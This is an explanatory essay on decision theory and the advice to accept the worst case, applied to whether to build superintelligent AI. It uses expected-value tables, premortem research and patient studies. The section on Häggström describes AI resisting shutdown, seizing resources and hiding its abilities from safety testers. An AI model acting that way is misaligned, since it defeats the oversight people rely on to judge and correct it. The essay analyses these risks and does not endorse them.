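# Accepting the Worst Case Before Deciding Whether to Build Advanced AI

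## What does it mean to accept the worst case before choosing?

People facing a risky decision are often advised to accept the worst case first, that is, to work out the worst thing that could happen and go ahead only if they could live with it. The advice usually concerns careers, money or medical treatment, but it also bears on whether to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans, which some researchers think could cause human extinction. Whether the advice helps there depends partly on what "accept" means, and people use the word for at least three different acts.

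*You Should Consider the Worst That Could Happen When Making a Decision* (Yeatman, 2017) gives an everyday example of accepting the worst case before choosing. Yeatman, a business consultant, was in her mid-twenties when her employer offered her a post in Singapore, which she knew almost nothing about. She thought that at worst she would hate it or fail, and would be living in her parents' basement within six months. She did not want that, but she decided she could swallow her pride and bear it, so she went. Her general rule is to take big risks, but only after identifying the worst outcome and being "pretty sure you can live with it". Business Insider's *Dale Carnegie said you can ask yourself a basic question* describes an older formula that Carnegie got from Willis Carrier. It adds a further step, which is to try to improve on the worst case after accepting it.

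Yeatman's list of what could go wrong left out outcomes worse than the basement, such as a plane crash or a fatal illness abroad, presumably because they were too unlikely. She had therefore already made a judgement about probability before she asked herself what she could live with. That is harmless when the decision is about a job in Singapore, but with AI, people disagree about whether extinction belongs on the list at all.

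### Three acts under one word

Acknowledging the worst case means counting a bad outcome as a real possibility when deciding. Reconciling oneself to it means making emotional peace with it, which is separate from judging how likely or how bad it is. The acceptance condition is a rule that one may choose an option only if one is willing to bear its worst possible outcome. Yeatman's advice does not distinguish between the three, which caused no problems in her case.

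Research on cancer patients shows the same confusion about what acceptance means. *Acceptance in Patients With Cancer* (Dekker, Welling and Labots, 2025) reviewed 54 studies of acceptance, 20 of which did not define it. Some of the others defined it as acknowledging the reality of the illness, some as feeling at peace or unafraid, and some as not trying to change the illness's course.

A person can know the worst case without being at peace with it, and the reverse is also possible. De Vincenzo, Quinto and colleagues (2025), in *Peaceful acceptance and struggle with terminal cancer*, call awareness of one's prognosis and emotional acceptance of it "distinct yet related", and cite earlier research on terminally ill patients who had one without the other. In that research, patients with emotional acceptance alone fared no worse in anxiety, depression and quality of life than patients who had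 both. Peace of mind is therefore a poor sign that someone has grasped the danger. Having both may also be uncommon. *Dignity Therapy Led by Nurses or Chaplains for Elderly Cancer Palliative Care*, a trial protocol, cites a study of 280 people with advanced cancer in which only 17.5% were both at peace and aware of their prognosis.

A patient deciding on an operation is a closer match for the advice than someone dying of cancer, who has no choice about dying. *Having surgery is necessary* (Normann, Ekerstad and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with sixteen frail older people in Sweden who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. One recognised that the risks must be much greater in old age. Another denied that age raised the risk, yet said that dying in the operation would have been fine after a good life, so that patient was at peace without an accurate view of the danger. A patient who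 did not want to die chose the risk of surgery over a slow death from cancer. Another felt there was no choice, did not think about it much, and just wanted it done. That patient seems to have gone into surgery without performing any of the three acts. All sixteen had survived and were interviewed six to 22 months after surgery, so some of their calm may be hindsight.

People can also understand the worst case without being at peace with it. *A Model of Death Preparedness in Patients With Advanced Cancer* describes a patient who understands that everyone must face death but still cannot accept it. Other people manage both. In *Patient and Public involvement to understand and inform the co-design*, Patel, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) consulted eight patients and carers about hip replacement after the age of 90, when about 2% of patients die within 90 days. "It's a chance you take" was a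 typical remark, and one contributor reported not having worried at all.

A person can also meet the acceptance condition without fully acknowledging what could happen. An intensive-care doctor in *Variability in clinicians’ understanding and reported methods of identifying high-risk surgical patients* remarks that many patients expect either to survive and be okay or to die, in which case it won't matter. Such a patient can sincerely decide that death would be bearable, and so satisfy the rule as she understands it, without ever having considered years of disability. One of the Swedish patients had wanted to get the surgery over with and had not imagined that life afterwards could be so bad.

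Taken strictly, the acceptance condition does not depend on probability. A 1% chance of an unbearable outcome rules out an option just as a 50% chance does. Patients do not generally choose like that. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* describes a study of people aged 60 or over with limited life expectancy, 74% of whom would refuse burdensome treatment if they expected to survive with severe physical impairment. But the number willing to have treatment fell as the bad outcome grew more likely. If the mere possibility of that outcome had decided their choice, its likelihood would not have mattered.

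The strict rule can also forbid every option. For the patient who did not want to die, death was the worst outcome of both having the operation and refusing it. If death was unbearable, the rule forbade both. One could soften the rule so that "willing to bear" means "willing to bear, given the alternatives", but then the patient is comparing options and needs a method for doing so.

### Options, states and outcomes

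Decision theory, the formal study of choice, supplies the usual method. An option is something the chooser can do. A state of the world is a way things might be that the chooser neither controls nor knows for certain, such as a patient's heart being strong enough to withstand an anaesthetic. Each combination of an option and a state gives an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory starts from a person's preferences among options, and that utility is a numerical measure of those preferences.

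Take a woman of 90 with a painful hip. Give death a utility of 0 and life with a good hip 100. To find a number for life with the painful hip, ask how large a risk of death she would run to be rid of the pain. If she would go up to 10% and no further, then keeping the hip is worth exactly as much to her as a 90% chance of 100, so its utility is 90. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out complications short of death.)

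The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When value is measured as utility, the name is expected utility:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

With a 2% risk of death, the operation has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98, compared with 90 for leaving the hip alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. By that rule, she should have the operation. The risk of death counts against the operation but doesn't rule it out by itself.

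The 2% comes from a national registry of past operations. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the chooser has probabilities like that, and "deep uncertainty" for cases where she can name the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Deep uncertainty is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Many cases fall in between, where someone can defend a range, such as 1% to 10%, but nothing narrower. Under deep uncertainty, the sum above is missing probabilities, and some people instead use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

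### How AI could cause extinction

Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that people could fairly soon build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Häggström adds that unless its developers make sure its goals match human values, it may develop quite different ones and put them ahead of human welfare. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

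The part about goals rests on two older ideas. One is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, including a pointless one. The other is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. The system would then have reason to act against humans who might switch it off or who want the same resources, even if it didn't hate them. Häggström adds that current systems already misbehave in laboratory tests and in use, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

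Häggström rejects the common objection that software without a body can only produce text. He answers that AI systems increasingly act through tools on the internet, and that a persuasive system could get people to do its physical work. He considers the timing the claim most open to reasonable debate. Even if every step is granted, the argument shows only that extinction *could* happen, not how likely it is, and Häggström says that no reliable probability estimates exist for the release of new AI models. His own guess is a double-digit percentage, which he concedes others may contest. Without reliable estimates, the decision is much closer to deep uncertainty than to the registry's 2%.

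### Build or hold back

A small example shows why the choice of rule matters. It has two options, Build and Hold back, and two states, one where advanced AI proves controllable and one where it does not. Extinction has the value 0.

| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 (extinction) |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are made up for illustration. The example also simplifies by treating every loss of control as fatal to everyone and Build as a single event, although development is gradual. Setting extinction at 0 is a convention. Doubling every number and subtracting 100 would change the values to −100, −20 and 100, but not which option has the higher expected value. The comparison depends on where Hold back falls between the other two outcomes, which here is two-fifths of the way from extinction to success.

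The value of Hold back depends on whose welfare counts, so anyone who enters 40 in the table has taken a side on that question, perhaps without noticing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and distinguishes two views. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Holding back then means that people now alive age and die much as people always have, while success might give them far longer lives, so Hold back could belong well below 40. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count. Extinction rules out all of those lives and holding back keeps them possible, so Hold back could belong well above 40, depending on how much of a good future requires advanced AI.

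"Pursuing advanced AI" also covers more than the top row. A government or company might build now, build later in the hope that safety research will make the left-hand column more likely, or never build. People who sound as if they want it never to be built sometimes want a very long delay instead. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

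Or it might build only after the system passes set tests. One example, which Häggström describes, is the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. OpenAI graded each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The highest grade became the model's overall grade, which limited what OpenAI would allow itself to do with the model. Häggström thinks such tests do not fundamentally work, because no finite set of them covers everything a model will meet in use, and because a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. The acceptance condition has a problem even if tests work better than he thinks. A test that catches some dangerous systems makes extinction less likely, which raises the expected value of building. But if the test can ever fail, extinction is still the worst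 possible outcome, and someone who applies the condition strictly must treat careful and reckless building alike.

In the table, acknowledging that AI could end humanity means keeping the right-hand column and giving it a probability above zero. Under the acceptance condition, anyone unwilling to bear extinction must cross out the Build row, however small the chance of extinction. Reconciling oneself to extinction changes none of the four numbers and neither probability, but a person who managed it could then meet the condition and restore the row, though the danger would be unchanged. Which of these acts, if any, should alter a rational choice between Build and Hold back?

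## Does facing the worst case improve judgement?

People who recommend facing the worst case mostly do so for its effect on the person deciding, but they claim different effects. Some say it calms people, some say it helps them weigh evidence fairly, and others say it leads to better plans. A person could easily get one of these benefits without the others, since someone can be calm and still have a bad plan.

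### Calm

The oldest version of facing the worst case is a mental exercise the Stoics took from an earlier Greek school, the Cyrenaics. The Roman writer Seneca made it popular in his letters. The Stoic pictures exile, poverty, illness or death in advance, so that the real thing will hurt less if it comes. In one letter Seneca tells his friend Lucilius to spend a few days on the cheapest food and in rough clothes, and then to ask himself whether this was what he had been afraid of. Lucilius would learn something about poverty and lose some of his fear of it, although a few days of poverty are easier for someone with a fortune to go back to. Seneca wanted to help him bear bad luck well, not to give him a way to choose between options.

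Willis Carrier's formula had a similar purpose. In *How To Stop Worrying And Start Living*, Carnegie reports that Carrier, the engineer who launched the air-conditioning industry, explained it to him. As a young man, Carrier had installed a gas-cleaning device at a glass company's plant in Missouri. The method was new, and the device didn't work well enough to meet his employers' guarantee. Carrier couldn't sleep. So he first worked out that, at worst, he would lose his job and his employers would have to remove the machinery and lose the $20,000 they had invested. Then he accepted that outcome, reasoning that he could find another job and the company could write off the money as research. He relaxed immediately and began trying to improve on the worst case. After several tests he found that another $5,000 of equipment would solve the problem, and the company made $15,000 instead of losing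 $20,000.

Carrier thought worry destroys concentration, and that he would probably never have found the solution if he had kept worrying. He may be right, but he used the formula after he had made his choice, when the device was in the plant and the company had given its guarantee. Carnegie supports the method with a line from the psychologist William James about accepting "what has happened". Yeatman accepted the worst case before she agreed to go to Singapore, when doing so could still change her decision. Calm is riskier before a decision, because fear may be the only thing stopping someone from making a bad bet.

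Carrier's second step also depended on facts about his situation. "No one was going to jail me or shoot me," he told Carnegie. His employers could afford to lose the $20,000. If the loss had been enough to bankrupt them, accepting it would not have calmed him.

A New York oil dealer in one of Carnegie's classes used the formula while he still had a decision to make. Some of his drivers had been cheating customers, and a man who claimed to be a government inspector demanded $5,000 to keep quiet about it. For three days the dealer couldn't eat, sleep or decide whether to pay. Then he told himself that at worst the publicity would ruin the business his father had founded, and he would have to look for a job. Once he had accepted that, he thought of asking his lawyer. The lawyer sent him to the District Attorney, who told him that the "inspector" was a crook wanted by the police. Calming down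 had let the dealer see an option besides paying and refusing.

Carnegie's most extreme case is Earl Haney, whose doctors considered his ulcers incurable. Haney bought a coffin, took it with him on a trip around the world, ate and drank whatever he liked, and came home healthy and ninety pounds heavier. If he had died on the trip, he could not have written to Carnegie about it. Carnegie tested his advice over five years by having students apply it and tell the class how it went, but he describes no comparison with people who kept worrying. His evidence that acceptance calms people is therefore mostly testimony from people for whom things turned out well.

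### Weighing the evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a similar exercise for a different reason. He thinks fear stops people from judging fairly how likely a bad outcome is, and he advises them to leave themselves a line of retreat, as Sun Tzu advised generals to leave one for the enemy. Suppose someone's employer is planning layoffs next month. Yudkowsky would have her imagine that she has lost her job, calculate how long her savings would last, check the job market and plan what she would do next, all before she estimates her chance of losing it. Imagining the loss doesn't commit her to thinking it likely. He hopes that picturing a frightening possibility as a thought experiment takes less courage than asking straight away whether it is true.

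People do avoid frightening evidence. One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that they had stopped listening to news reports about global warming, and that this was harming their ability to think rationally about it. Yudkowsky reassures readers partly by saying that people get over things, even paralysis. Another reader objected that in some places, a Muslim who accurately pictures becoming an atheist has to picture being killed for it. A line of retreat therefore helps only if the person could recover from the outcome they imagine.

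Nate Soares gives harsher advice. He tells people to picture the worst case in detail and come to terms with it, without telling themselves that it would be fine, that it wouldn't be their fault or that they would handle it. He argues that if someone can't think about an outcome without panicking, it has infinite weight in their decisions, because they can't consider any option that might lead to it. Once they have thought it through, its weight becomes finite. It might still decide the matter, but only after they have compared it with everything else.

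Soares's approach is close to the opposite of the strict acceptance condition, which ignores probability. He accepts the *chance* of a bad outcome, which is different from being willing to bear the outcome itself. At 18 he pictured himself as a bitter old man whose plans to change the world had all failed. He decided that trying was worth the risk of ending up that way, without convincing himself that it would be okay. Someone who thinks this way can accept a 5% risk of something terrible and refuse a 50% risk of the same thing.

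Soares applies the exercise to extinction too. His work sometimes involves conversations with powerful people that have a small chance of dramatically affecting humanity's future, and the first of these left him shaken. A friend asked whether he had come to terms with the possibility that he might set off a chain of events that ends the world. He hadn't, so he repeated the exercise for these larger stakes. He says he is now harder to shake and has the impression that he thinks more clearly, though he grants that he might have got used to such conversations anyway. Another friend, who was panicking about a career change, tried to face the worst and couldn't, but still changed careers successfully.

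### Better plans

Psychologists have tested the claim about plans more thoroughly, mostly by studying the premortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein promoted for project teams. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, team members separately write down possible reasons, and the team uses the reasons to strengthen the plan. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misreported the result. People who imagined that the event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

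Gallop and Bischoff did assess quality, in a 2016 experiment that Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, potentially catastrophic risks that the people on that project had missed. This is encouraging for anyone trying to foresee unlikely disasters, although the experiment had only about twenty teams.

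Premortems also make people less confident. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students assessing a university's plan for a security breach. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so some reduction is probably healthy, but neither study shows that the students judged the plans' chances more accurately. In the lockdown experiment, the premortem group's confidence also rose the most after the students suggested solutions. An AI developer could likewise imagine a catastrophe, list some safeguards and feel reassured, whether or not the safeguards would work.

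*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against the advice. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined a bad result became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined a good one. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. When they could then improve their results, for example by doing more research, they did no more to improve them than anyone else.

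A premortem also differs from imagining the worst case, because plans usually fail in ordinary ways. In one experiment, 82 people gave more reasons for failure in a premortem than in an exercise that asked for worst-case scenarios. An earlier experiment with 72 people found no significant difference in the number of reasons.

Expecting the worst seems to help some people more than others. In the 1980s Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied what they called defensive pessimism, the habit of setting low expectations and going over everything that could go wrong, even after past success. They gave students puzzles and told some of the students to expect to do well, given their grades. Defensive pessimists who were told this did worse than those who weren't. Spencer and Norem (1996) later had people prepare mentally in different ways before playing darts. Defensive pessimists threw best after picturing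 mistakes and how to correct them, while optimists threw best after relaxing. Telling everyone to face the worst may therefore help one group and hurt the other.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the technique for identifying risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that some participants may water down a strategy "in a futile effort to minimize all risk", and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. Someone who wants to build advanced AI could make the same complaint about holding back. Judging that complaint requires estimates of how much upside is lost and how much risk is removed, which a list of reasons for failure does not provide.

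### Vivid outcomes and their probabilities

A premortem asks people to treat failure as certain. That is fine for finding reasons for failure, but afterwards they have to go back to thinking about probabilities, and frightening outcomes may make this harder. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance, so the probability made much less difference to what students would pay.

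Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments has not held up. When both prizes were certain, 70% of their participants chose $50 over a kiss from their favourite film star, but when each prize had only a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, repeated this experiment with more than 7,000 people and found no such switch, but it didn't repeat the shock experiment. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) found something similar to the shock result. People paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between medicines with possible side effects than when choosing between sums of money. The effect is probably real for some frightening outcomes, but not for every outcome that stirs emotion.

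If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, someone who has pictured it vividly may react to a 1% risk and a 70% risk in much the same way. But with the invented values in the table, building is the better choice at 1%, with an expected value of 99 against 40 for holding back, and the worse choice at 70%, where its expected value falls to 30.

Imagining an outcome can also change how likely it seems. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and low energy, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also tried to imagine having it thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when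 they were hard to picture.

Picturing extinction could therefore push someone's estimate in either direction. Someone who has read a detailed story about an AI takeover may find it easy to imagine and overrate the danger, while someone who tries and fails to imagine it may decide that it won't happen. How easily a person can imagine a takeover is poor evidence of whether it will happen. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's approach, which puts the imagining before the estimate. One could instead write down an estimate first, do the exercise, and then check whether new evidence or arguments explain any change.

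### A worst case that nobody survives

Carrier's third step, improving on the worst case, requires someone to be left to do it. Carrier still had an employer and a device he could fix. If Yeatman had ended up in her parents' basement, she could have looked for another job from there. One's own death is harder to improve on, but other people survive it, and Haney had promised his relatives that he would be buried in the family plot. After extinction, there would be no relatives and no one to learn from the mistake. Even the Stoics who thought that fire would one day consume the world expected the world to begin again.

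The third step can still be useful if people take it before the disaster, by making extinction less likely. But people can work on preventing extinction without making peace with it. Carnegie's claim that people who have accepted the worst have "nothing more to lose" is also dangerous here, because people still have everything to lose until extinction happens. A developer who felt otherwise would be a bad person to put in charge.

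Calm might still help people whose work requires them to think about extinction. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky explains how he copes with expecting extinction. He refuses to play the cliché of the man driven mad by impending doom, reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and decides to stay sane. He doubts that this will work for many others. He insists on keeping that decision separate from his beliefs about what will happen, so he doesn't stay calm by lowering his estimate of the danger.

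One reader objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on the world outlasting them might have no idea what a sane response would be. Another reader argued that people can stay stable by pushing away information that challenges them. That argument fits the cancer patients who were at peace without knowing their prognosis.

People may picture extinction in detail and still miss much of what is at stake. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked participants to compare three outcomes, in which no catastrophe happens, a catastrophe kills 80% of people, or a catastrophe kills everyone. Participants judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought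 the step to extinction was by far the greater loss, because it also removes all future generations. Only about a quarter of the American participants given the basic version agreed that this difference was greater. When the researchers told another group that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived, about three-quarters agreed.

They explain this by saying that people think about immediate deaths and not about long-term consequences. Vivid imagining could make this worse, since deaths are much easier to picture than generations who never exist. On the impersonal view, someone who does Soares's exercise conscientiously could still leave out most of the loss. On the person-affecting view, they would leave out very little, so the majority's first answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

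Making peace with extinction might also weaken the effort to prevent it. None of these experiments tested that. Participants in Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's studies imagined failing but weren't asked to accept it. Carrier kept working after he had accepted losing $20,000, but he still preferred to avoid the loss. If acceptance makes extinction seem less bad to someone, building advanced AI will look better to them even though nothing about the AI has changed. Soares's ban on excuses is a sensible precaution against this. The Swedish patient was at peace with dying in the operation, which is reasonable in old age, but extinction would also kill people who have barely started their lives.

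## Does admitting that extinction is possible change an expected-value calculation?

Suppose a government is choosing between Build and Hold back, and its adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would be uncontrollable. She calculates an expected value of 90 for Build and 40 for Hold back, so she recommends building. A minister objects that she has forgotten that everyone could die, but her calculation already includes that possibility, which lowered Build's score from 100 to 90.

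If the adviser has filled in the table properly and given each state a probability, her calculation already includes how bad extinction would be and how likely it is. Admitting that extinction is possible doesn't change the result, and subtracting more points for it would count it twice. If the minister cut Build from 90 to 70 "because of extinction", he would in effect be valuing extinction at −200 instead of 0. If he thinks it is that bad, he should change the number in the table, where other people can argue with it.

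What matters is the size of the risk. If p is the probability that AI proves uncontrollable, then

EU(Build) = 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 100(1 − p)

Hold back is worth 40 in either state, so Build has the higher expected value as long as 100(1 − p) is more than 40, which means as long as p is below 60%. This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options have equal expected value. For other values in the table, the formula is

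break-even risk = (success − Hold back) / (success − extinction)

People who disagree about AI can agree on this way of reasoning. Bostrom uses it when he compares life expectancies with and without superintelligence. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist but agrees that one should consider the pros and cons of any action.

However, the adviser's calculation may be incomplete. She may have wrongly given extinction zero probability, misjudged how bad it would be, overlooked an option or failed to look for evidence. In each case, acknowledging the worst case can change her recommendation.

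### A probability wrongly set at zero

If the adviser had never taken extinction seriously, she would have given it a probability of zero, and Build would have had an expected value of 100. If she now puts the probability at 10%, Build falls to 90, which is still far above the 40 for holding back, so she still recommends building. If she puts it at 70%, Build falls to 30 and she should recommend holding back. In both cases she accepts that AI could end humanity. Accepting this rules out a probability of zero, but she still has to estimate what the probability is.

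Admitting that extinction is possible can also affect later calculations, even if it changes nothing today. The standard rule for learning, called conditionalisation, is to replace one's old probability for something with its probability given the new evidence. If the old probability was zero, the new one will be too, whatever the evidence. Someone who started at zero and followed this rule could watch AI systems escape control in test after test and still think extinction impossible, whereas someone who started with a probability of one in a thousand would have become worried.

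People can assign extinction a probability of zero because certainty is rewarded. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes the "incredible certitude" of policy analysis, where researchers routinely make exact predictions from limited data and unsupported assumptions. He thinks they are tempted to do this partly because the public rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. Forecasting AI's contribution to the economy while ignoring the chance of disaster would be an example, as would forecasting certain doom.

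Other people haven't thought of extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the economists Karni and Vierø that someone who thinks of a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratio. Suppose the adviser had thought AI three times as likely to be a triumph as an expensive flop. If she now gives extinction 20%, the triumph gets 60% and the flop 20%. Some philosophers reject this rule, and it looks doubtful here. If she has just realised that AI might be powerful enough to kill everyone, she should probably think a flop less likely, relative to a triumph, than she did before. She also has to choose the 20% herself, because the rule doesn't set it.

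Some theorists think people should treat very small probabilities as zero no matter how much is at stake, an idea that goes back to the Bernoullis in the eighteenth century. That might justify ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but hardly a 10% chance.

### A misjudged value

Making peace with extinction affects the calculation differently, because it may change the value someone gives to extinction. Suppose the adviser raises that value from 0 to 20 and leaves the other values the same. Building is now worth 100(1 − p) + 20p, or 100 − 80p, and the break-even risk rises from 60% to 75%. At a 70% risk, she would previously have held back, because building was worth 30 and holding back was worth 40. Now she would build, because building is worth 44.

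One way to check the new number is to ask her whether she would really prefer the gamble it implies, a 70% risk of killing everyone, to holding back. If the idea horrifies her, she has become calmer about extinction without thinking it any less bad, and she should put the value back to 0.

If she says yes, expected utility theory alone can't show that she is wrong, because it requires her preferences to be consistent but largely leaves open what she should want. We can still ask what changed her mind. Perhaps she had imagined extinction as slow and agonising and now has good reason to think it would be quick. That would be an insight, because she has learned something about the outcome, although most of what makes extinction bad would remain. If she has only got used to the idea, the change is an error, because her calm doesn't make anyone else's death less of a loss.

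The adviser is choosing for everyone, so her own values may not be the right ones to use. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains that when consequentialists use expected utility to decide what is morally right, they replace the chooser's own values with either the value of each outcome from an impersonal point of view or the value she would give it if she gave other people's lives the consideration morality requires. On either approach, peace of mind gives her no reason to raise the value of extinction from 0 to 20.

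Facing the possibility of extinction can also show someone that they had underestimated the loss. Pettigrew estimates the losses in Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and usually has ten billion people on it. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people might then lead to the loss of just under 8,000 billion years of human life, because humanity would take up to a thousand years to recover. If the war killed the last 1% too, more than nine billion billion further years would be lost, over a million times as much.

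Because the table keeps the value of extinction at 0, counting these future lives raises the value of Hold back. Suppose it rises from 40 to 95. Build is then better only if 100(1 − p) is more than 95, so the break-even risk is 5%. Earlier, the adviser's recommendation stayed the same when she raised her estimate of the risk from zero to 10%. With Hold back at 95, the same change reverses her recommendation, because Build is worth only 90.

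Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in developing technology can be best if they make extinction less likely. His 2026 paper favors shorter delays, but it reaches that conclusion on the person-affecting view. He says he left the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done".

Even if we count future generations, Hold back may be worth less than 95, because those generations will exist only if humanity survives without advanced AI. Bostrom thinks the risk of extinction from other causes will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear. If humanity held back and still had a 30% chance of dying out before achieving much, the value of Hold back would fall from 95 to 66.5 and the break-even risk would rise to 33.5%.

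### Missing options and missing evidence

The adviser's table has only two rows. The philosopher Katie Steele has suggested that the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should err on the side of caution, is best understood as advice about how to set up a decision. On her view, a decision-maker should list all the available options and describe their outcomes fully before applying a rule such as maximising expected utility.

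Suppose the adviser puts the risk at 70%, and thinking about how the disaster would happen leads her to a third option: building later, after more safety research. She estimates that this would cut the risk to 20%, and she values success at 90 instead of 100 because some people would die waiting for it. Building later is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 40 for holding back and 30 for building now. Like Carnegie's oil dealer, who thought of his lawyer only after he had faced losing the business, she needed to consider the worst case to find the option. Once she has added it to the table, she can compare its expected value with the others as usual.

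Acknowledging the danger can also give her a reason to investigate it. If she put the probability of extinction at zero, research into whether AI is controllable would seem a waste of money. At 50%, Build is worth 50 and Hold back is worth 40, so she would build if she had to choose immediately. But if a free and perfectly reliable test could tell her whether AI was controllable, she could build if it was and hold back if it wasn't, a plan worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always look for free evidence that may bear on the decision. Evidence about advanced AI is neither free nor perfectly reliable, so she would also have to consider what she would lose by waiting for it.

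### Why follow expected value at all?

One older argument for following expected value is that people who do so get better results over many decisions. This is a poor reason to gamble with extinction, because if the gamble fails, no one will be left to make up the loss through later decisions.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument in 1944 that also covers choices people make only once. They considered someone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

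- Completeness: of any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise identical.

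They proved that anyone who satisfies all four acts as if she were maximising expected utility. So if the axioms are requirements of rationality, a rational person's choices will fit expected utility theory even if she never calculates expected utilities. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money.

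Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles come with known probabilities, like lotteries. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the argument to choices where people have only their own beliefs to go on. He used similar axioms and showed that a person's preferences reveal her probabilities as well as her utilities. If she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, for instance, she must think rain more likely than heads. (Bets are an awkward way to measure belief in extinction, since nobody would be around to collect.)

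The axioms don't determine how bad extinction is. Someone who values it at −900 can satisfy all of them, and her break-even risk would be 6%. But she can't refuse every risk of extinction, however small, because the continuity axiom implies that if success is better than holding back, some risk of extinction is small enough to be worth taking for it.

Many people find continuity hard to accept because they think no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. Some defenders of the precautionary principle still reject continuity and give avoiding catastrophe priority over everything else. Orri Stefánsson objects that their theory is too sensitive to trivial differences, and they have replied to him. Treating extinction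 as infinitely bad doesn't help either, because not building advanced AI also carries some chance of extinction, from a pandemic or an asteroid, so both options would be infinitely bad.

Other critics reject completeness. The adviser might be unable to rank longer lives for people alive today against the existence of future generations, yet not consider the two equally good. She would then have no single number to enter for Hold back, and so no single break-even risk.

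The most famous objection is probably the one the French economist Maurice Allais raised against independence. In one version, a lottery has 100 tickets. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or take a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Most people take the certain $2,400. Now suppose those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. You then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and most people switch to the $2,500. But in both versions the 66 tickets pay the same under either option, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice.

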